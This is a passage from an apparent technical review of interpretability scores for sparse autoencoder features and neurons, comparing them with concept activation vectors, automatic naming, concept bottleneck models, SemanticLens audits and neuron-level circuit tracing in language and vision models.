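A wider SAE can sometimes improve both the average MS and reconstruction. Going from one feature per neuron to four in CLIP's last layer raised the average MS from 0.16 to 0.23 and reconstruction from 66.8% to 74.1%. Beyond that, reconstruction improved slowly while the average MS fell. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025), which tests SAEs on words with several meanings, also found that wider dictionaries help up to a limit. In its tests, the SAE designs with the best balance of sparsity and reconstruction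 did not always separate meanings better.

A fair comparison of SAE types should therefore hold reconstruction roughly constant. Matryoshka SAEs have higher MS than BatchTopK SAEs of the same size, but they reconstruct the activations less well. In CLIP's last layer, a Matryoshka SAE with four features per neuron reconstructs about 74% of the variance, as does a BatchTopK SAE with only two. The Matryoshka SAE still has a higher average MS, 0.23 against 0.17.

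### Training for a higher score

Zimmermann and colleagues suggest training networks to be interpretable, rather than only measuring their interpretability. This would require a differentiable approximation of the MIS, because training relies on calculating how a small change in each weight would affect the objective. A small change usually leaves a unit's 200 most activating images the same, and DreamSim's similarities do not depend on the network, so the MIS does not change. Occasionally one image replaces another and the score jumps. The MIS therefore provides no useful gradient for adjusting the weights.

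A differentiable version would need to replace the fixed set of top images with weights that change smoothly with activation. The MS already does this. If $W$ is the total weight of all pairs, then, leaving aside the effect of the rescaling,

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{MS}}{\partial \tilde a_n} = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{m \neq n} \tilde a_m\,(s_{nm} - \mathrm{MS}).$$

Training on this score would raise a unit's activation on images whose similarity to its other active images is above the current score, and lower it on the rest. For the parrot feature, the derivative of the score with respect to the activation on the ruler image is about −1.2, so training would push that activation towards zero.

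Rare features would be a practical problem because networks learn from small batches. The SAEs in this study used 4,096 activation vectors at a time, so a feature active on one image in 10,000 would have at least two active images to compare in only about 6% of batches. The procedure would have to store activations from earlier batches, which go out of date as the network changes.

Some researchers have trained models to have related properties. *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity* introduces another score for features and a guided SAE, which uses labelled concepts during training to determine where each concept is represented. Someone has to name the concepts first, which gives up one of the main advantages of an SAE. In the nearest precedent for whole networks, Leavitt and Morcos trained networks to be more class-selective, and this reduced accuracy. Training for a higher MIS might also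 reduce accuracy, since the MIS fell during ordinary training as accuracy rose.

Training only the SAE for a higher score would avoid this, because the original network stays the same. The drawback would then be poorer reconstruction.

Zimmermann and colleagues also warn that researchers could produce networks that score very well on the metric but remain hard for people to understand. This could happen, for example, because the MIS uses only 400 of more than a million images. A unit could learn an extra, very strong response to plain blue pictures while still responding confusingly to everything else. Its top-activating examples would all be blue, so its score would be high.

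That unit would get a lower MS if it were still fairly active on many other images, but a feature could get a high MS by becoming so rare that it responds only to a few near-duplicates. An SAE could also raise its average MS by learning many copies of one readable feature. Pach and colleagues checked for copies in an SAE with about 12,000 features and found that only 20 of 75 million pairs shared at least 11 of their top 16 images. They had not trained that SAE on the score, however, and one trained on it might behave differently.

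A network could also score well with units it hardly uses. Neither score depends on a unit's outgoing weights, so training could produce clear detectors for parrots and rulers while the network relied on units or layers that nobody scored.

Researchers could guard against some of this by keeping part of the evaluation out of training. They could train with one measure of similarity and test with another, ask people to predict activations in the middle of a unit's range, and ablate the high-scoring units to see whether the network still depends on them.

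## Joining unit scores with concept tests, attribution and circuit tracing

An interpretability score leaves out much of what an auditor needs to know about a unit, including a label for the concept it represents and its effect on the output. Several other methods can supply this information, and the auditor could use the score to check whether the units those methods select are readable.

| Method | Starting point | What it adds to a score |
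|---|---|---|
| Concept activation vectors | A concept that a person chooses | Whether the output is sensitive to the concept |
| Automatic naming | A unit | A word or phrase for the unit |
| Concept bottleneck models | A set of named units | Predictions that depend only on those units |
| Attribution | An output | How much each unit contributed |
| Circuit tracing | An output | How the contributing units affect one another |

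### Testing a concept that a person chooses

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) tests whether a classifier uses stripes to recognise zebras. The researchers run pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures through the network, then train a linear probe to tell the two sets apart by their activations in one layer. The direction $v$ that the probe learns is the concept activation vector. For some concepts, 30 pictures from a search engine were enough.

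Their test, TCAV, measures whether moving an image's activations slightly along $v$ raises the network's score for a class. If $h_k$ is the function that turns the layer's activations $f(x)$ into the score for class $k$, the sensitivity on image $x$ is

$$S_k(x) = \nabla h_k(f(x)) \cdot v,$$

and the TCAV score is the share of the class's images $X_k$ on which the sensitivity is positive:

$$\mathrm{TCAV}_k = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S_k(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

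If a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra score on 850 of 1,000 zebra pictures, the TCAV score is 0.85. The size of the increase doesn't matter, so a tiny increase on every picture would give a score of 1. In the last layer before the output, the gradient is the same for every picture, so the score can only be 0 or 1.

Even a random set of pictures produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training about 500 times with different random pictures and accept a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. This check removed a misleading result in which "dotted" seemed important for zebras.

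The researchers also tested TCAV in a case where they roughly knew the right answer. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. Each picture had a word written on it, and the word matched the picture's class more often in some networks' training data than in others'. Testing the networks on pictures without words showed which ones had relied on the words, and the TCAV scores closely matched these results. Fifty people tried to judge whether the picture or the word mattered more to a network by looking at saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that affect an output most. They were right only 52% of the time, about as often as by guessing.

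In a medical test, the network graded diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. TCAV found that aneurysms mattered for grade 1, although doctors associate them with a higher grade. The network often graded grade 1 cases too high. The finding is useful for diagnosing this error, but it depended on someone thinking to test for aneurysms.

### Whether a concept vector is readable

A concept vector is a fixed direction, so it is a unit and could have an interpretability score. The MIS of Zimmermann and colleagues needs only a ranking of images, and $f(x)\cdot v$ provides one. No published study seems to have calculated the MIS of concept vectors. The closest precedent is an index in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, which applies to any direction and averages the similarity among the five images that activate it most.

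A low MIS would be a useful warning that the vector separates the training pictures without giving an understandable ranking of other images. A high MIS would not show that the vector's name is right. When Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes by their closeness to a vector for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes. A "CEO" vector that mainly responded to pinstripes could get a high MIS.

A score can check a concept's name only if it uses that name. A researcher could give a judge the name as the description, then measure how well the judge predicts which new images activate the vector. This is the usual automated interpretability score, except that a person supplies the description.

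### Naming units automatically

*CLIP-Dissect* (2022) introduced a way to name the units of any vision network with the help of CLIP. CLIP turns each image $i$ into a list of numbers $I_i$ and each candidate word $j$ into a list $T_j$. Their product,

$$P_{ij} = I_i \cdot T_j,$$

measures how well the word fits the image. The program also records the unit's activation on every image and gives the unit the word whose column of $P$ most resembles these activations. If a unit is active on the same images that CLIP matches with "snow", its name is "snow".

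The program returns the best available word even when no word fits well, so a neuron that responds to both cars and cats still gets a single name. An interpretability score could help, since a low score would be a reason not to trust the name.

### Predicting through named units

Names matter most in a concept bottleneck model, which calculates how strongly each named concept is present in an image and then predicts the class from those values alone. A user might see that the model predicted "ball pit" because of "colorful", "spheres" and "fence". Early versions needed training images labeled for every concept. Later versions had a language model propose concepts for each class and used CLIP to detect them, but CLIP may not be able to detect every proposed concept.

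Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, avoid this problem by finding the units first. They train an SAE on the output of CLIP's image encoder, using a general collection of captioned images. They then compare each feature's decoder direction $d_j$ with CLIP's representation $T(w)$ of each of the 20,000 most common English words:

$$\text{name}_j = \arg\max_w \cos\bigl(d_j, T(w)\bigr)$$

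(The paper's formula has a minimum where it should have a maximum, but the text describes it correctly.) Finally, they train a linear classifier on the feature activations, with a penalty that keeps most weights close to zero. The bottleneck reduced accuracy very little. With one version of CLIP, this classifier was 79.5% accurate on ImageNet, compared with 80.2% for one trained directly on CLIP's output. On Places365, a collection of scenes, both were 55.1% accurate.

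The names also made a useful repair possible. Rao and colleagues trained a model on a version of Waterbirds in which the background and the bird always agreed, allowing it five concepts per class. They then kept only the concepts related to birds:

| Accuracy | All concepts | Only bird concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 98.6% | 96.8% |
| Waterbird on water | 93.3% | 91.4% |
| Landbird on water | 71.3% | 86.6% |
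| Waterbird on land | 57.5% | 71.3% |

Worst-group accuracy rose by almost 14 points without any images of waterbirds on land to learn from. As with SHIFT, the units had to be readable, but the researchers didn't need a score to find them, because a person can read ten names in a few seconds.

A score would be more useful before the classifier is trained, to decide which features to name. In a user study by Rao and colleagues, participants saw less in common among a feature's top-activating examples when the feature's direction was further from its nearest word. The cosine used for naming is therefore already a rough interpretability score, and it takes no extra computation. No one seems to have compared it with the MIS.

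Keeping the low-scoring features without names might be better than deleting them. Because the classifier is linear, its designer can calculate exactly how much of each prediction comes from unnamed features and report this to the user.

### What a wrong name does

When Rao and colleagues removed the word "bridge" from their vocabulary, two features with that name were renamed "prague" and "lisbon", apparently because those cities have well-known bridges. Adding more specific terms changed the names to "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge".

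A wrong name doesn't change the model's predictions, since the classifier uses only the activations, but it can do harm when a person acts on it. Someone who wants a scene classifier to ignore where a photograph was taken might delete the feature named "prague" and lose a bridge detector. The name would also mislead anyone checking whether the classifier relies on bridges, because they would find no feature with that name.

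The MIS couldn't reveal this mistake, because it doesn't use names and a bridge detector should score well. An automated interpretability score probably could, since the name "prague" would not predict activity on a bridge in San Francisco.

Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-SAE*, instead choose the names in advance. Part of their SAE learns concepts such as "beard" and "eyes" from two kinds of labels. A vision-language model labels whether each concept is present, and a segmentation program marks where it is. A second part, with 36 units that have no preset names, then learns to reconstruct whatever the named part leaves out, so the SAE can still discover new features.

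The location labels seem to keep the named units focused on their concepts. Ding and colleagues trained the units only on facial concepts and compared how well they reconstructed a ResNet-18's activations for the face and for the background. In three layers, the background error was 1.40 to 1.47 times the face error. The ratio was about 1 for a competing method, but that method had learned only whether each concept was present, not where, so the comparison favored Ding and colleagues' method.

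If a unit can predict "beard", the network's activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution researchers about what they conclude from the presence of information. Ding and colleagues also edit the concept values to try to correct wrong predictions, which tests more directly whether the network uses the information.

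### SemanticLens

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines naming, scoring and attribution. For each neuron, SemanticLens takes the images that activate it most, usually 30, and crops them to the part the neuron responds to. It passes the crops through a network such as CLIP and averages the resulting lists of numbers. The average places the neuron in the same space as words and pictures, so a user can search a network's neurons for "watermark" as they would search a collection of photographs.

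SemanticLens gives each neuron the best-fitting label from a list the user supplies. If no label fits better than empty text, it leaves the neuron unlabelled, so it is less likely than CLIP-Dissect to give an unclear neuron a label that doesn't fit.

SemanticLens calculates three scores. If $v_1, \dots, v_n$ are the lists of numbers for a neuron's $n$ example images, its clarity is their average similarity:

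$$I_{\text{clarity}} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i} \sum_{j \neq i} \cos(v_i, v_j)$$

To score a neuron's polysemanticity, the program divides the examples into two clusters, adds up the vectors in each cluster, and subtracts the cosine similarity of the two sums from 1. To score the redundancy of a set of neurons, it finds each neuron's most similar partner and averages those similarities.

Polysemanticity can distinguish neurons that have the same clarity. Suppose that 15 of a neuron's examples show dogs and 15 show trucks, with similarities of 0.8 within each group and 0.2 between the groups. Its clarity is 0.49 and its polysemanticity is 0.75. A second neuron responds to an abstract pattern, and any two of its examples have a similarity of 0.49. Its clarity is also 0.49, but its polysemanticity is only about 0.06. A person should look for two meanings in the first neuron and one difficult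 meaning in the second.

Dreyer and colleagues recruited more than 218 people on Mechanical Turk to test clarity, polysemanticity and the similarity measure behind redundancy. The measures' correlations with human judgments were above 0.74. In another task, people picked the odd one out of three concepts, and the calculated measures often did better than the participants. The researchers point out that paid workers may rush. The tests also cover only how people perceive a neuron's examples, which is easier than predicting its activations on new images.

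In SemanticLens, larger and more accurate convolutional networks tended to have clearer neurons, whereas average MIS tends to fall as accuracy rises. Both results could be right, because SemanticLens used cropped images and scored only the last hidden layer.

### Auditing a classifier with SemanticLens

Dreyer and colleagues audited how a ResNet-50 recognised an ox. They listed valid concepts, such as curved horns and a wide muzzle, and spurious ones, such as palm trees. They then compared every neuron in the last hidden layer with both lists and used attribution to measure how much each neuron contributed to the "ox" prediction. Several important neurons matched spurious concepts, including carts, palm trees and Indian people.

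The researchers first found some of these cues through unlabelled neurons. In an earlier layer, several neurons with large contributions matched none of the labels, so the researchers looked at their example images. They found neurons for Indian people, palm trees and watermarks, all of which are common in the training pictures of oxen. The paper gives the number 179 both to the neuron for Indian people and to a neuron in the same layer that it describes as detecting long fur. Either one of the numbers is a misprint or the same neuron responds to both.

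They then generated pictures that contained the cues but no ox. Pictures with a single cue almost always got a lower ox score than pictures of real oxen (AUC above 0.98). For pictures of an Indian person pulling a cart under palm trees, the AUC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the network's top five predictions more than half the time. The cues therefore affect the network mostly in combination. An audit of 26 more ImageNet classes found spurious or background concepts in every one, such as snow for "shovel" and a child for "screwdriver".

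The audit also found no neuron that matched the cattle breeds Angus and Hereford. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that the network needs more training data on them. The network may instead represent the breeds by combinations of neurons, which a search of single neurons would miss.

Their last example shows the risk of relying only on neuron names and attribution. In a VGG-16 that classified skin lesions, they found neurons for rulers, plasters and reddened skin, and attribution confirmed that these contributed to the predictions. They removed 40 of the 512 neurons in the last hidden layer. Separately, they retrained the network on images with such artefacts added at random. Either method slightly improved accuracy on clean images, from 71.4% to 72.8% for melanomas. But the network without the 40 neurons remained very sensitive to artefacts, evidently because the remaining neurons carried enough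 of the same information. Adding a red tint still reduced its accuracy on other lesions by more than 20 percentage points. Only retraining reduced the sensitivity much.

Dreyer and colleagues chose neurons for these audits by label and contribution, not by clarity or polysemanticity, which they used to compare networks and training methods. Their tool combines all these methods, but the audits don't test whether filtering neurons by a score would improve the results.

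### Tracing circuits through neurons

Circuit tracing extends attribution by estimating how the contributing units affect one another. The result is a circuit, a small network of units that should account for one behaviour. Researchers have mostly built circuits from SAE or transcoder features because they considered neurons too hard to interpret.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons looked at the wrong neurons. Each layer of a language model contains a block called an MLP, which expands its input into a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each one, and compresses the result. Earlier work used the compressed output, but Arora and colleagues use the longer list, where individual neurons are more likely to specialise because the function acts on each number separately.

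They tested this on grammar. After "The secretaries near the cars", Llama 3.1 8B should prefer "have" to "has". The circuit's quality depends on the difference $m$ between the logits of the two verbs:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit alone}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{nothing})}$$

"Circuit alone" means that every unit outside the circuit stays at its average activation. If the difference is 4 for the full model, 0 with every unit at its average and 3.8 for the circuit alone, faithfulness is 0.95. Researchers also measure completeness by checking that the behaviour disappears when they remove the circuit and keep everything else.

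The longer list gave circuits about 100 times smaller than the compressed output did. SAE features still had a small advantage until Arora and colleagues replaced integrated gradients with another attribution method, RelP. With RelP, circuits of about 200 neurons were nearly perfectly faithful and complete, which made them about as sparse as circuits of SAE features. Neurons also leave no reconstruction error, unlike SAEs.

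RelP multiplies a neuron's activation by the slope of the output with respect to it:

$$A_j = a_j \, \frac{\partial m}{\partial a_j}$$

For sentence pairs that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, the change in activation replaces $a_j$. When calculating the slope, RelP treats the model's attention weights and other nonlinear parts as constants. It also halves the slope wherever the model multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. Without this halving, multiplying the input by the slope for a product such as $h = (ax)(bx)$ would give $2h$, counting the contribution twice. RelP needs one backward pass through the model, while integrated gradients needed ten in these experiments.

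### Steering a circuit

Arora and colleagues next traced how the chat version of the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 neurons with large contributions and selected 23 whose automatic descriptions were particularly meaningful. These formed six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying the name of a capital. For five of the six groups, changing the activations changed the model's answer. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capital of another state instead.

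A single neuron, described as responding to "is" in text about state capitals, also had a large effect. By varying its activation, the researchers could make the model name the state instead of its capital on most of 50 questions about state capitals. This is good evidence that some ordinary neurons are both interpretable and important.

A follow-up, *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), automated the grouping and the descriptions. ADAG groups neurons that depend on the same input words and push the same outputs up or down. It then writes two descriptions for each group, one of the input words the group depends on and one of the group's effect on the output. A simulator uses each description to predict the real values, and the correlation between predicted and real values is the description's score.

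The second score measures whether a model can predict from a description how the units affect the output. The MIS and most automated scores don't cover this effect.

For eight groups that researchers assembled by hand, a language model's descriptions scored an average of 0.77 for inputs and 0.81 for outputs, compared with 0.78 and 0.65 for a human expert's. The comparison favored the language model because it used the best of the model's 20 attempts, chosen by the same score. For outputs, the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5, also wrote the descriptions and made the predictions.

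In the Dallas example, the model normally gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Ablating a group that ADAG had labelled "Dallas Texas" reduced this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Ablating most of the other groups individually had little effect.

The labels were less reliable in a more practical test. Arora and colleagues studied a prompt that made the model give unsafe medical advice in 28% of its answers. Ablating a group labelled as a redirection to safety raised the rate to 88%, as one would expect. But ablating another group, labelled "medication safety deflection", reduced it to zero, the opposite of what one would expect from the label.

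### When the largest nodes are hard to read

Circuits of neurons are small, but people may still be unable to understand them. Faithfulness measures whether a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, and a circuit of 200 unreadable neurons could do this perfectly. In the Dallas example, the readable explanation uses 23 of 257 neurons, or 9%. Arora and colleagues also excluded 12 neurons by hand because they were always active and seemed to carry no information about the task.

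It would help to report how much of a circuit's attribution passes through readable units. If $R$ is the set of units whose interpretability score is above some threshold, that share is

$$E = \frac{\sum_{j \in R} |A_j|}{\sum_j |A_j|}.$$

Suppose a circuit accounts for nearly all of a behaviour, with a faithfulness of 0.95, but its readable neurons supply only 30% of the attribution. A person can then follow less than a third of what the circuit does. As with dominant features, a plain average of the neurons' scores could hide this.

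A low score on general text may understate how interpretable a unit is within a particular task. In the grammar circuit, one neuron's automatic descriptions mentioned the Portuguese word "podem" and "direct references to objects or concepts". The researchers read its examples alongside the task and found that strongly negative activations marked plural subjects in English, such as "they". The neuron's role in choosing the verb was much clearer than its descriptions suggested. Large nodes with low scores therefore most need re-examining within the task.

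### One search in three orders

The order in which someone combines these methods affects what they find. In an invented example, an engineer wants to know which background cues a classifier uses to recognise ambulances. The last hidden layer has 2,000 units, and ten of them respond to such cues and affect the prediction, though the engineer doesn't know this.

1. Attribution: the engineer keeps the 100 units with the highest average contribution to "ambulance". Eight of the ten background units remain. The other two have large effects on only a few images, so their averages are low.
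2. Score: the engineer keeps the 50 of these with the highest MIS. Five background units remain. The other three respond to several unrelated things.
3. Name: a program names the 50 units, and the engineer picks out 12 names that don't describe an ambulance. Four are background units. The fifth responds to hospital entrances, but its name is "emergency", which seems harmless.
4. Causal test: the engineer ablates the 12 units one at a time. Three of the background units turn out to matter. The fourth seems not to, because one of the polysemantic units that the score removed carries the same cue.

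The search finds three of the ten. The order of the first two steps matters because the engineer keeps lists of fixed length. With fixed cutoffs for contribution and MIS, a unit would have to pass both in either order. Taking the 500 units with the highest MIS first, then keeping the 50 with the largest contributions, selects clearer units but allows smaller contributions. This adds the two units that are rarely active and drops one that is only fairly clear.

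A third option is to ablate each of the 100 units selected in the attribution step before scoring them. Suppose 25 of them noticeably change the accuracy on ambulances when ablated. The engineer then looks closely at the images for each of those 25 and uses the MIS only to decide how long to spend on each unit.

| Background units | Number | Attribution, score, name, test | Score, attribution, name, test | Attribution, test, close inspection |
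|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, high average contribution | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Fairly clear, high average contribution | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Unclear, high average contribution | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Clear, large effect on a few images | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Total found | 10 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

The third search finds more because it keeps unclear units and because looking at the images shows that the name "emergency" is misleading. It takes more computing and more of the engineer's time per unit. It still needs a final test on pictures that show the cue without an ambulance, because ablation shows only that a unit affects the model's output, which is also true of a unit for flashing lights.

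The third search still misses the two units that carry the same cue, because each makes up for the loss of the other. Ablating units in groups with similar effects, as ADAG does, could reveal them. The two rarely active units need a different ranking, such as by each unit's largest contribution on any single image.
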